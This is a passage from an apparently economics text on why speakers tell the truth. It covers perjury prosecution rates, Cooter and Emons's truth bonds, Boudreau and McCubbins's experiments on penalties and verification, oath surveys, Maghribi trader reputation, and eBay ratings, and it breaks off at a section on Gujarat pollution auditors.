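Perjury prosecutions have remained rare. A 1997 parliamentary answer in Hansard gives official counts for England and Wales up to 1995. Prosecutors charged 149 people with perjury in 1979, and courts convicted 135. In 1995 the figures were 232 and 193. Even ten times the 1995 number of charges would be fewer than one for every 500 of the 1.36 million defendants in magistrates' courts in 2025, as counted in the government's *Criminal Justice Statistics, December 2025*. In the United States, Cooter and Emons, relying on a *Washington Post* report, counted 87 federal perjury cases among nearly 50,000 criminal cases in 1997.

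None of these figures gives p, the chance that a particular lie will lead to punishment, because nobody knows how many lies witnesses tell. John Pitt Taylor, who wrote the 1851 act, argued ten years later that perjury could not be a serious problem, since courts had convicted only thirty-five people of it the previous year. But as a judge, he was reluctant to send suspected perjurers for trial when asked, because prosecutors usually failed to prove such cases.

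Suppose that one lie in a thousand leads to a conviction, and that a particular lie is worth 10,000 pounds to the witness. With p at 0.001, the deterrence condition requires

F > 999 × 10,000,

which is just under ten million pounds. Few witnesses could pay such a fine. As for prison, the longest sentence for perjury that the Crown Court imposed between 1979 and the 1997 answer was five years. If a witness would give 100,000 pounds to avoid each year, the threat of five years deters him only from lies worth up to about 500 pounds.

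Perjury law therefore doesn't seem to explain why witnesses with much to gain would tell the truth. But a witness may act on the risk he imagines, which may be far higher than the real one. If he thinks the risk is one in twenty, the penalty only has to exceed 190,000 pounds, and five years in prison would be enough. The real risk also depends on the lie, and is much higher for one about a medical degree than for one about the colour of a light. Cooter and Emons find that prosecutors tend to act when they have clear proof, and one of their examples is a surgeon who repeatedly inflated his credentials as an expert witness.

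Witnesses with a lot to gain may often lie. Cooter and Emons consider slanted testimony endemic, and cite a study of 312 disputed paternity cases in Chicago in which 93 percent of the people tested had lied in some respect about their sexual relationship. The study is weak evidence for that number, since it relied on lie detectors and one of its authors headed the laboratory that ran the tests. But these people had a strong motive to lie about events nobody else had seen, and the threat of a perjury charge may well have meant little to them.

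### What a liar loses without a perjury charge

A party caught lying under cross-examination may lose the case, even if no one prosecutes him for perjury. Suppose a driver suing for 50,000 pounds has a 40 percent chance of winning if he testifies honestly. A lie about the traffic light would raise that to 60 percent if the jurors believed it. If the other side's lawyer exposed the lie, the jurors would doubt the rest of the driver's evidence, and his chance would fall to 10 percent.

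On average, then, a successful lie gains him 10,000 pounds and an exposed one costs him 15,000, so he can expect to lose money by lying if the chance of exposure is above 40 percent. If he is a surveyor and exposure would also cost him 25,000 pounds in lost clients, the threshold falls to 20 percent. A good lawyer with a few documents might well have that much chance of exposing the lie, but the chance of a perjury conviction is probably far lower.

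By the same reasoning, the threat of losing the case does not deter a driver who is bound to lose if he tells the truth. He may as well lie unless he cares about his reputation or a perjury charge. Many guilty defendants are in this position. Perhaps unsurprisingly, the British Home Office described perjury by defendants as a "not very serious matter" in 1898, the year they gained the right to testify on oath.

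It is hard to say how often cross-examination exposes a lie. Jurors may notice when a witness's own letters contradict his story, but Fisher says there is little evidence that ordinary people do much better than chance at telling truth from lies, and that they tend to rely on worthless clues. Jurors also rarely find out whether they believed the right person. They give a verdict without reasons, and appeal courts will not revisit their judgments about who was lying. An honest party therefore cannot be sure that the jurors will believe her, and a dishonest one has less to fear than if lawyers and jurors could reliably expose lies.

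### Truth bonds

Cooter and Emons propose that an interested witness should post a "truth bond", money the witness loses if later evidence contradicts the testimony. The court would have to prove only that the statement was wrong, not that the witness had lied, so a penalty would be much more likely than under perjury law.

Their numerical example fits the mother in the paternity suit. Suppose she thinks the poorer man is the father but is not sure. Later evidence will point to him with probability two thirds and to the rich man with probability one third. The gains and bonds below could be in thousands of dollars.

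| What she says | Gain | Bond | Chance of losing the bond | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably the poor man (the truth) | 5 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Probably the rich man | 7 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 5 |
| Certainly the poor man | 11 | 18 | 1/3 | 6 | 5 |
| Certainly the rich man | 17 | 33 | 2/3 | 22 | −5 |

With these bonds, the witness can't do better than telling the truth, and slightly larger bonds would make the truth strictly better than anything else she could say. The bonds also discourage her from exaggerating her certainty, which perjury law hardly addresses. Because each bond depends on what the witness would gain, the pedestrian with no stake in the collision would post nothing. Perjury law gives the pedestrian a small reason to sound less sure than she is, because a court might mistake her error for a lie.

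Cooter and Emons would let the opposing side ask for the bond and pay a fair price for it. If an honest witness would lose a bond of 3 one time in three, the fair price would be 1. The opposing side has to pay the court, because paying the witness would compensate her for the risk and cancel the bond's incentive. If she refused a reasonable bond, the court would give her testimony less weight.

The main difficulty is that the scheme needs later evidence that is better than the trial. A biological test can settle who a child's father is, but nothing similar may ever turn up about the traffic light. If the chance of contradiction in the second row were one in a hundred, the bond would have to be 200,000 dollars instead of 3,000, and few witnesses could raise that much. The court could instead let the verdict decide who loses a bond, but then witnesses would have a reason to say what they expect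 the court to believe. For example, an unknown doctor who disagreed with a famous one might testify that he agreed.

The bargaining also has problems. The opposing side may demand too large a bond, so a judge would need a fair idea of what the witness stood to gain. Once she has testified, both sides would do better to make a private deal than to pay the court, which weakens the threat of a bond. Cooter and Emons acknowledge this problem and leave it unsolved. They also note that a bond on her testimony does not make her mention anything she would rather leave out.

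### Paid experts

An expert witness who pleases the side that hired him is more likely to be hired again, so he too gains from slanting his testimony. He is also much harder to catch. Anyone can check whether a case cited by a lawyer exists, but an economist who testifies that a company has less than 20 percent of a market can defend the figure by arguing about what counts as the market. If no evidence could show that he was wrong, p is zero, and neither a perjury charge nor a bond would deter him.

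An expert witness may also be sincere. Cooter and Emons quote a committee of British jurists as saying that lawyers normally choose experts for the views they already hold. Suppose eighteen of twenty economists would put the company's share below 20 percent and two would put it above 50. The plaintiff hires one of the two and the defendant hires one of the eighteen. Both say what they believe, but jurors who hear one expert on each side may think the profession is evenly divided. Boudreau and McCubbins's *Nothing But the Truth?* found in an experiment that competing testimony can still improve jurors' decisions. But their *Competition in the Courtroom* found that competing testimony alone did not lead unsophisticated subjects to decide as sophisticated ones did.

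Cooter and Emons suggest asking the expert a question that has a checkable answer. A lawyer could ask an economist what proportion of disinterested economists, given the same facts, would agree with his testimony, and ask him to post a bond on the answer. If he said half and a survey found one in ten, he would lose the money. Someone would have to pay for such surveys at least some of the time, or he would have no reason to fear losing the bond. An expert who admitted that few of his colleagues agreed with him could still argue that they were wrong, but the jurors would know that he was in the minority.

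## Laboratory and survey tests of penalties, verification and oaths

Researchers can rarely tell from a trial whether penalties and questioning led the jurors to the truth, because they usually have no independent way to check the disputed event. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins replaced that event with maths problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Every problem had a known answer, so they could count the speakers' lies as well as the listeners' mistakes.

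The experiment included 324 students. Listeners had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each problem. They earned 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave the problem blank at no cost. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenter showed the correct answer to two students, the experts, who each told the listeners "a" or "b". One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who answered wrongly. The other expert's payoffs were the reverse. The listeners knew that the experts had opposing interests, but not which expert gained when listeners answered correctly.

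Listeners also could not judge the experts as people. The experts sat behind partitions, the experimenter passed on their statements, and the pair changed from problem to problem so that nobody could build a reputation.

In Lupia and McCubbins's model, such a pair should be useless, because each expert is as likely to be an opponent as a friend (c is one half) and following his advice is no better than guessing. Boudreau and McCubbins compared this cheap talk with versions that added an external force. In some, an expert lost $15, $5 or $1 for every false statement. In others, the experimenter checked both statements, always or half of the time, and replaced any false one with the correct answer before the listeners heard it. Some of these versions added a conditional penalty of $1 or $2, which an expert paid only if a check caught his false statement.

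The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change whose 95 percent confidence interval includes zero.

| Condition | Truthful statements, against competition alone | Correct answers, against no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14* |
| $15 penalty | +44 | +56 |
| $5 penalty | +45 | +50 |
| $1 penalty | +41 | +51 |
| 50% verification | +5* | +23 |
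| 50% verification, $1 if caught | +41 | +46 |
| 50% verification, $2 if caught | +35 | +40 |
| 100% verification | +22* | +54 |
| 100% verification, $1 if caught | +46 | +58 |
| 100% verification, $2 if caught | all statements true | +60 |
| Exchange of reasons, free | −11* | +44 |
| Exchange of reasons, $1 each time | −5* | +43 |

### What a lie was worth

With 11 listeners, the usual number, the conflicting expert gains $5.50 if they all answer wrongly and loses $5.50 if they all answer correctly. Each listener he turns from the right answer to the wrong one is worth $1 to him, so a lie can be worth at most $11. A $15 penalty should therefore deter him whatever he expects the listeners to do. A $5 penalty should deter him only if he expects to mislead fewer than five listeners, and a $1 penalty only if he expects to mislead fewer than one.

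The conflicting expert could hardly expect to mislead all 11 listeners, because the other expert usually told them the truth. In competition alone, listeners were 37 points more likely to answer correctly when both experts told the truth. They seem to have assumed that two opponents who agree must be right, which was a good rule because both experts lied on the same problem only twice. When the conflicting expert lied, he broke that agreement, and about four of the 11 listeners no longer answered correctly. The lie earned him roughly $2 if those four left the problem blank and $4 if they all answered wrongly, so by this estimate the $5 penalty was large enough to deter him after all.

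The $1 penalty raised truth-telling by 41 points. Experts who shared the listeners' interests already had no reason to lie, so most of that increase must have come from experts whose interests conflicted with the listeners'. Boudreau and McCubbins had made no prediction for the smaller penalties. They point out that an expert gains little by lying about a problem so easy that nobody would believe the lie, but listeners hardly need advice on such problems.

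Truth-telling did not differ significantly between the three penalties, but the analysis covered only 492 statements across 11 conditions, or about 45 in each, so it could have missed a real difference. The confidence interval for the effect of the $1 penalty runs from 15 to 67 points, so this penalty clearly had some effect but may have worked considerably less well than the $15 one.

### Why verification alone did not make experts honest

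When the chance of verification is 50 percent, a penalty deters lying only if the penalty (F) exceeds the gain from the lie (G). A $1 conditional penalty, charged when a check exposes a lie, should therefore stop only lies worth less than $1. The conditional penalty raised truth-telling as much as a $1 penalty that experts paid for every lie. Without any penalty, a 50 percent chance of verification barely changed what experts said, as the model predicts.

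When verification was certain, no lie could reach a listener, so the conflicting expert neither gained nor lost anything by lying. Some experts apparently lied anyway. A one-dollar penalty gave them a reason to prefer the truth, and truth-telling rose by 46 points instead of 22.

In these conditions, the experimenter corrected the experts' false statements, so the listeners did not need the experts to be honest. The listeners' correct answers rose by 54 points when verification was certain and by 23 points when there was a 50 percent chance of it.

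Most real-world checks test only part of a statement. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) gave a speaker two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9. In one version of the game, the hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. The speaker wanted the listener to accept any hand, but the listener wanted to accept only good ones. The speaker stated a value for each card, and in some groups the listener could then look at one.

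Speakers with bad hands reported them truthfully 12 percent of the time when nobody could check and 19 percent of the time when the listener could, not a significant difference. They had little to lose by lying, because listeners rejected nearly every hand that the speaker admitted was bad, as well as about 95 percent of the hands in which they caught a lie. Checking still helped listeners, who made the right decision 78 percent of the time with a check and 52 percent without one. They did about as well when the speaker chose which card to show, because he nearly always showed the higher one, and if even that was low, the hand was probably bad.

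### Exchanging reasons

In the last two conditions in Boudreau and McCubbins's table, the experts could argue. Each had up to three chances to give a reason for his answer or respond to his opponent, and the listeners then read a transcript. Nobody faced a penalty or a check. The conflicting expert lied on every problem and the other told the truth, so they never agreed. Correct answers still rose by more than 40 points.

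The listeners probably checked the reasons themselves. A student who cannot solve a problem in 60 seconds may still recognise a sound step when shown it, or notice a wrong one from the other expert. This depends on how well she can follow the argument. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins report that listeners who read such exchanges still did significantly worse on hard problems than on easy ones. A juror listening to two economists argue about what counts as a market may face a task closer to the hard problems.

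Charging the experts a dollar each time they gave a reason made no significant difference. Both kinds of expert paid, so the listeners could not tell them apart by who paid.

### One speaker instead of two

Small penalties had much less effect when listeners heard only one expert. In *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, Boudreau (2007) used the same kind of maths problems with 369 students, again at stakes of 50 cents per correct answer, and gave each group a single informed speaker. The speaker profited when the listeners were wrong, except in one condition where speaker and listeners had common interests.

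| Condition | Average earnings per problem |
|---|---|
| No advice | $0.13 |
| Speaker with common interests | $0.42 |
| Conflicting interests, $15 penalty | $0.39 |
| Conflicting interests, $5 penalty | $0.10 |
| Conflicting interests, $1 penalty | $0.17 |
| Conflicting interests, 100% verification | $0.39 |
| Conflicting interests, 90% verification | $0.25 |
| Conflicting interests, 70% verification | $0.16 |
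| Conflicting interests, 50% verification | $0.23 |
| Conflicting interests, 30% verification | $0.08 |

In the verification conditions, speakers also paid $2 if a check showed that they had lied. The results for the $5 penalty and for 70 and 30 percent verification did not differ significantly from those with no advice.

A lone speaker has more to gain from a lie because nobody contradicts him. If the listeners believe him, the lie may be worth close to $11, so a penalty of $1 or $5 is not enough to deter him. This would explain why the smaller penalties worked so much better when there were two experts. But a $5 penalty should not do worse than a $1 penalty, or 70 percent verification worse than 50 percent, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Boudreau kept the same speaker throughout each session of about 12 people, so the 39 listeners in the $5 condition may have heard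 only three or four speakers. One persistent liar could have lowered the average a good deal.

The 90 percent condition suggests that listeners can also be too suspicious, since they seem to have doubted a source that was almost certainly right. The speaker's expected penalty for a lie was $1.80 and his expected gain was at most $1.10, so the deterrence condition held. Even if he had lied every time, a listener who copied whatever she heard would have been right nine times in ten and averaged 40 cents per problem. The listeners averaged 25 cents. Some of the shortfall may be carelessness, since Boudreau and McCubbins mention that students in the coin-toss experiments called heads only 86 percent of the time when the experimenters paid them to call heads whatever the coin showed.

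The strongest penalties and verification helped the least knowledgeable listeners most. Without advice, students with low SAT maths scores earned 7 cents per problem, while those with high scores earned 25 cents. With a $15 penalty for lying, low scorers earned 36 cents and high scorers 43. With certain verification, low scorers earned 43 cents and high scorers 42. This gap also closed in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments with two experts, sometimes with small penalties.

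### Why a dollar might be enough

A small penalty may be enough to deter someone who already dislikes lying. If a lie would earn an expert $3 but cause him $2.50 worth of discomfort, a $1 penalty makes it not worth telling. Some of the experts may have reasoned this way, but it would be odd if most of them were that close to indifferent. Dislike of lying also seems weak when interests conflict. Burdea and colleagues note that people lie about 20 percent of the time in typical experiments where they privately report something for money, but close to 80 percent of the time in some experiments with a speaker and a listener. In Boudreau and McCubbins's exchanges of reasons, no expert whose interests conflicted with the listener's ever told the truth.

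Another explanation, from Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's *Why Don't People Lie More?* (2025), is that people overestimate how convincing the truth is. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia had 100 students each record a video about a real news story and another about an invented one. The students expected 67 percent of viewers to believe the true video, but only 56 percent did. They expected 51 percent to believe the false video, and 52 percent did.

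In a further experiment, students chose whether to record a true video for $10 or a false one for $20. When they were paid only if a viewer believed them, 67 percent chose the truth, compared with 18 percent when they were paid regardless. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that many people who appear honest are partly trying to be persuasive. They estimate that a modest dislike of lying, worth about $3 to a student who is indifferent to risk, could account for the rest.

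This could well matter for the bicycle seller, who wants the buyer to believe him and may fear that a lie will show. But it explains little about the maths experts, because the listeners never saw or heard them, and an expert with conflicting interests loses money when listeners believe a true statement. At most, he might have thought that a lie would mislead fewer people. He would have thought so without a penalty too, so this cannot explain why one dollar changed his behaviour.

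A penalty also affects how people see what they are doing. In the basic version of the experiment, naming the wrong answer may feel like a legitimate move in a game. Once the experimenter announces a penalty for false statements, it looks more like an offence. Experiments with oaths give some support to this idea. In *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Jacquemet and colleagues asked participants to sign a promise to tell the truth before playing a game in which lying earned them more money. The oath roughly halved lying when the instructions called false statements lies, and had a weaker effect when the wording was neutral. No penalty enforced the oath, so it must have worked by changing how people saw their own conduct.

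If the $1 penalty worked the same way, the announcement mattered more than the dollar. Boudreau and McCubbins could have tested this by telling one group that lying was against the rules without charging anything for it, but they did not. With a single speaker, Boudreau found that the same $1 penalty added only four cents per problem to listeners' earnings, which suggests that disapproval is not enough when a lie is worth much more than the penalty.

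Penalties and checks might also make people less honest, because someone who would have told the truth anyway may resent the suspicion. The best-known evidence of this is Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In its experiment, one player decided how much money to give to another, who could first set a minimum. Many people gave less when the other player set a minimum than when he left the amount to them. The experiment measured generosity, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to honesty.

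In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, no penalty or check significantly reduced truth-telling. However, the experiment was not well suited to detecting whether penalties and checks weaken voluntary honesty, because there was little of it to begin with. The experts with common interests had money to lose by lying, and most of the others were already lying. The risk is probably greater among people who usually tell the truth without supervision, such as colleagues reporting their own mistakes.

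### Do listeners respond to oaths outside the laboratory?

In the laboratory, listeners know exactly what penalty a speaker faces for lying. Boudreau and McCubbins even quizzed their listeners on the rules and paid them 25 cents for each correct answer. By contrast, someone who reads that an expert testified under oath has to work out that he could face a perjury charge, and that this gives her a reason to believe him.

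Lupia tested the effect of oaths in a survey experiment published in 2004, using data from a 1998 telephone survey of 1,067 Americans. Interviewers told respondents that a safety expert had either "said" or "testified under oath" that the federal government should keep control of air traffic, or that it should let private companies take over. They then asked who would be managing air traffic control a year later. Experts thought the government would be, so Lupia counted that answer as correct. He found that sworn testimony made respondents' predictions more accurate.

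Nyhan (2010), in *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion*, reanalysed these data. When the expert favoured government control, the oath made respondents more likely to predict it. When he favoured private companies, the oath seems to have made respondents less likely to give the correct answer, although that estimate is only just compatible with no effect. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the oath made the expert more persuasive but did not reliably lead to a reasoned choice. The oath had little or no overall effect on similar questions in the same survey about Medicare premiums and side-impact airbags.

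Nyhan also ran three studies of his own:

- In a national telephone survey of 514 people, he compared claims made in a press release with the same claims made in testimony before Congress. The issues included Social Security and the war in Iraq.
- In an online study of 283 students, an independent expert made factual claims, for example that side-impact airbags significantly reduce deaths, either to the press or under oath.
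- In a study of 102 students and local residents, those who read about sworn testimony also saw a photograph of a witness with his hand raised.

Testimony rarely made a clear difference to what people believed, what they predicted or which policies they favoured. One exception was in the telephone survey, where Republicans were less supportive of limits on malpractice awards when experts from the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office testified against the claim used to justify the limits than when the same experts issued a press release.

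Lupia's result could be due to chance. Nyhan reports about 30 estimates of the effect of testimony, with 90 percent intervals. Even if testimony had no effect, about three of these intervals would be expected to exclude zero. But many of them are wide enough to include a modest effect.

Another possible explanation is the wording. Lupia's expert testified about what the government *should* do, which is an opinion, and a witness who misstates his opinion runs almost no risk of a perjury conviction. A listener who understood this would have no reason to believe him more because of the oath. Nyhan suggests that testimony may have so little effect because perjury is rarely prosecuted, especially over opinions about policy. The oath may still have changed predictions about air traffic control, because people who hear that an expert has testified may infer that the government is taking his proposal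 seriously. Nyhan suspects something similar happened in his student study. Respondents who were not Republicans became less likely to expect a ban on outsourcing government work after hearing that an economist had testified against it before Congress, perhaps because they thought Republicans controlled Congress.

But the claim about airbags was factual, and the oath did not make it more convincing either. Perhaps respondents already believed an independent expert who spoke to the press, since he had a reputation to lose and no obvious reason to lie. They may also have thought he was sincere but mistaken, and an oath does not prevent honest mistakes.

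The laboratory and survey results are compatible because the participants had different information. The maths students knew that one expert wanted to mislead them, and knew the exact penalty he would face for lying, whereas Nyhan's respondents knew neither the size of the penalty nor the chance that anyone would impose it. A better test would use a speaker with an obvious motive to lie about a checkable fact, and tell only some of the respondents what had happened to the last witness caught lying.

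## Reputation among medieval traders and eBay sellers

In the laboratory, the experimenter collected the penalties for lying, but customers can impose a penalty themselves by refusing to deal again with a seller who has cheated them. A shop that sells bicycles every month can lose a good deal of business this way, while the man selling his used bicycle has nothing to fear because he doesn't expect to meet the buyer again.

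### When future trade is worth more than a lie

Suppose that customers' trust brings the shop a profit of V each month, and that if it cheats one customer it will lose all of that profit from the next month on. Profit later is worth less to the owner than profit now, so let d, the discount factor, be the value today of one dollar next month. The profits he would lose are worth

dV + d²V + d³V + … = dV/(1 − d).

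If cheating brings a one-time gain of G on top of this month's honest profit, it does not pay as long as

G ≤ dV/(1 − d).

If V is 10 dollars and G is 100, the future profits are worth 190 dollars to a patient owner with a d of 0.95, so he stays honest. They are worth only 10 dollars to an impatient owner with a d of 0.5, so he cheats. The future profits equal G when d is G/(G + V), or about 0.91.

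Even a patient owner may have a low d if his business might close. If he values next month's dollar at 99 cents but has a 10 percent chance of closing each month, d is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. His future profits are worth about 82 dollars, so he cheats. An owner in his last month has no future profits. If his customers know the date, they won't trust him that month, so he has no trust to protect in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Repeated dealing therefore works best when nobody knows which sale will be the last.

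The prospect of losing future profit deters lying like the fine in the one-shot deterrence condition, and it too works only if the lie is likely to be discovered. If customers discover the lie with probability q, the patient owner expects to lose 190q dollars in future profit by cheating. He stays honest only if q is above about 53 percent.

If a shop cheats a customer who buys a bicycle every eight years, it loses little when she doesn't return, but it may also lose other customers if she tells them. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) prove in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* that sharing such information can keep traders honest even if no two of them ever meet twice, provided that each trader knows how their next partner has behaved and future trade matters enough to all of them.

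### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example is a group of Jewish merchants from the western Muslim Mediterranean who traded from Spain to Constantinople in the eleventh century. Hundreds of their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, stored discarded papers that might contain the name of God.

A merchant in Fustat could avoid a voyage by sending goods to an agent in Palermo, but he could not see what price they fetched, so the agent could report a lower price and keep the difference. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the merchants solved this problem by acting as what he called a coalition. They wrote to one another about how agents behaved, and an agent who cheated one member could expect the others to refuse to hire him.

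Greif argues that a merchant would turn down a capable agent who had only cheated somebody else because such an agent has less to lose by cheating again. Suppose an agent can gain 100 dinars by cheating and has a d of 0.9. If he has a clean record and can always find another employer, a profit of about 11 dinars a period is enough to keep him honest. If nobody else will hire him, and each period there is a 10 percent chance that his current job will end for reasons unrelated to his conduct, his effective d falls to 0.81 and it takes about 23 dinars a period to keep him honest. A merchant who cares only about his own costs will therefore hire the agent with the clean record, unless finding him costs more than the difference.

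The letters describe a rumour that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. Even after he cleared his name, he had trouble finding partners, apparently because of the rumour. Another trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold an associate's pepper cheaply and then got a better price for his own. He shared the extra profit with the associate, though the law did not require it and he planned to do less business with the man. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, thinks he was protecting his reputation with other traders.

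In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) rejected this account. They pointed out that the traders registered partnerships in court, collected debts through Jewish and Muslim judges, and formed partnerships with Muslims, whom a Maghribi boycott could hardly threaten. They also doubted that news travelled well enough. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders often disputed what others said about them, and Khallūf himself told his associate that they would never have become partners "had I listened to what people say". If a boycott ended when the accused paid compensation, someone might also make a false accusation to collect it.

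Greif replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts, but he found little sign that a court could stop an agent abroad from cheating. The sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cited contained only four court disputes among Maghribis about an agent's conduct. Courts also had trouble reaching people who moved away. In 1085, one trader was still trying to get an account from a partner who had been avoiding him for about ten years. As for outsiders, Greif counted between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 partners and agents.

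Some of the argument is about the meaning of single words. Edwards and Ogilvie took one letter to mean that someone had accused Abūn in a court of law. Greif replied that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. He also denied having described an exclusive coalition, although in the definition that Edwards and Ogilvie quote from his 1989 article, each member hires only other members.

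The small number of lawsuits is weaker evidence that courts mattered little than it may seem, as Greif recognises, because a court that deterred cheating would also hear few cases. Boycotts would likewise be rare if the threat of them deterred cheating. In one dispute, the two kinds of penalty seem to have worked together. A merchant in Fustat complained to a court several times about his agent in Tunisia, without success, and then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west". People who owed the agent money withheld it. Greif considers this a boycott, while Edwards and Ogilvie connect it with the arrival of a legal document. The document may have convinced people that the complaint was serious.

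The two sides ended up closer than their tone suggests. The published 2012 version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* accepts that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped to enforce agreements, but says they also used the law, much as European merchants did. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, considers much of the criticism of Greif valid but still finds that the business community used reputation to enforce agreements, though rather differently from how he proposed. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, uses more than 200 letters to propose how reputation could work when news travelled slowly. If traders in each town share gossip and a few reliable correspondents connect the towns, a merchant can learn what he needs to know without every trader having to hear all the news.

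The letters therefore make it likely that the threat of losing future trade helped keep agents honest. They are much weaker evidence that this threat could have kept them honest without courts.

### A judge who only keeps records

Gossip becomes harder to rely on as a market grows, because nobody can follow the conduct of thousands of strangers. Milgrom and colleagues showed that a judge could solve this problem even if he could not force anyone to pay. Their example was the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from all over Europe traded in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries and a cheat could avoid paying by going home.

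In their model, a merchant can pay the judge before dealing with a stranger to find out whether the stranger has failed to pay an earlier judgment. If the stranger has a clean record, they trade. A merchant who is cheated can complain, but only if he made the inquiry first. The judge then awards damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records this and tells any merchant who later asks about him.

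A cheat will pay damages of J if refusing would cost him more in lost trade. Cheating will not be worthwhile in the first place if J is at least as large as the gain. Both conditions hold when

G ≤ J ≤ dV/(1 − d).

With the patient shop owner's numbers, any award between 100 and 190 dollars works. Merchants have a reason to pay for the inquiry, because a merchant who skips it cannot complain if he is cheated, so others can cheat him safely. They also have a reason to avoid anyone with an unpaid judgment, because he has already lost his future trade and has no reason to be honest.

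The inquiries cannot be too expensive. If they cost each merchant five dollars a month, V falls from 10 to 5 and the future trade is worth only 95 dollars. No award is then both large enough to deter cheating and small enough for a cheat to pay willingly. The judge must also be fairly honest, since he could demand bribes by threatening to blacken a merchant's record. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, but they do not examine all of them.

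Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public authorities enforced contracts at the fairs. If they are right, the fairs are not an example of record-keeping alone making strangers honest, though the model still shows that it can.

### The same postcards under two names

The auction website eBay keeps records much as the judge does, but users can rate one another without proving anything. In the early 2000s, the buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after an auction. Every listing showed the seller's score, the number of people who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively.

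Many studies had found that sellers with better scores got higher prices, but those sellers may also have had better goods, clearer photographs or quicker answers to questions. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem with an experiment. An established dealer in vintage postcards prepared matched pairs of lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name, which had an extremely high score, and the other under a new name with no history. The web pages were similar, and the shipping and payment arrangements were the same. Buyers were willing to pay more under his usual name, by 8.1 percent of the selling price.

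That is a modest penalty for losing a good name. A dealer who takes a buyer's money, keeps the postcards and sells them again gains roughly the price of one lot. If he then has to start over under a new name, he loses about 8 percent on each sale, so it takes 13 sales at the lower price to leave him worse off for having cheated. An established dealer who sells every week would probably not risk it, but someone who plans to sell a few things and leave might. The experiment covered only one dealer and one inexpensive kind of goods, so the figure could be quite different for laptops or jewellery.

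In a second experiment, the same team compared new sellers who had one or two negative ratings with new sellers who had none. Buyers were willing to pay both groups about the same. They may not have noticed the negative ratings, because the listing showed only the net score and they had to click on it to see the details. An observational study by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which Resnick and colleagues summarise, supports this explanation. It found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

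### How a reputation can mislead

A seller with a bad record on eBay could register again under a new name and start with a clean record. If buyers treated newcomers as well as established sellers, a cheat would lose nothing by doing this. Resnick and colleagues, citing a 2001 paper by Friedman and Resnick, conclude that buyers have to put newcomers at some disadvantage, even though this also hurts honest ones. Friedman and Resnick's remedies include charging an entry fee for each new name and issuing each person a single name that they cannot replace.

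Ratings can also be too favorable. Buyers on eBay gave sellers negative ratings only 1 percent of the time, and only about half left any rating. Some probably stayed silent to avoid trouble, since a seller could answer a negative rating with one of his own. This silence reduces the seller's expected loss from cheating, which depends on q, the chance that others find out. If only half of cheated customers report being cheated, the patient shop owner expects to lose 95 dollars by cheating, which is less than the 100 he gains. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, which removed the threat of retaliation but left sellers with less protection from unfair buyers.

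A seller may write favorable reviews of his own products or pay others to write them. Reviewers can often lie without penalty, because readers cannot tell who wrote a review or whether the writer bought the product. AI has made false reviews cheaper to produce. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (2025), Meng and colleagues asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Participants were right 50.8 percent of the time, about the same as chance, and language models did no better.

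This makes it more important to check that the reviewer bought something. On eBay, only people who have completed a transaction can rate each other, so a seller who wants a false rating has to arrange at least a sham sale. Governments have also added penalties. The US Federal Trade Commission has banned fake reviews, including AI-written ones, since October 2024. Britain has banned them since April 2025, and its competition authority can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. But if nobody can recognise a false review by reading it, investigators need other evidence, such as payments or groups of linked accounts.

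Even a completely accurate record can mislead. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who hears repeatedly from the same speaker without knowing whether he is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may tell the truth for a long time, because each true statement makes the listener more willing to believe the next. When a decision is important enough, he lies, and she never trusts him again.

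The same thing can happen with an ordinary seller who has no wish to harm anyone. If his future trade is worth 190 dollars, he will be honest whenever cheating would gain him less than that, and he may build up a perfect record selling postcards. He will still cheat the first buyer who sends him 5,000 dollars for a camera. That buyer should consider how much future business he would lose by cheating her, because his record covers only sales on which cheating would have gained him too little. She could also use an escrow service, which holds her money until the camera arrives, although Resnick and colleagues note that people on auction sites rarely did.

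## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The deterrence condition assumes that checkers report their findings honestly, but they too may gain by lying. If the bicycle seller could choose and pay the website's inspector, the buyer would learn very little from a favourable inspection. Until 2015, the state of Gujarat in western India relied on checks of this kind to control factory pollution.

### Auditors chosen by the factories

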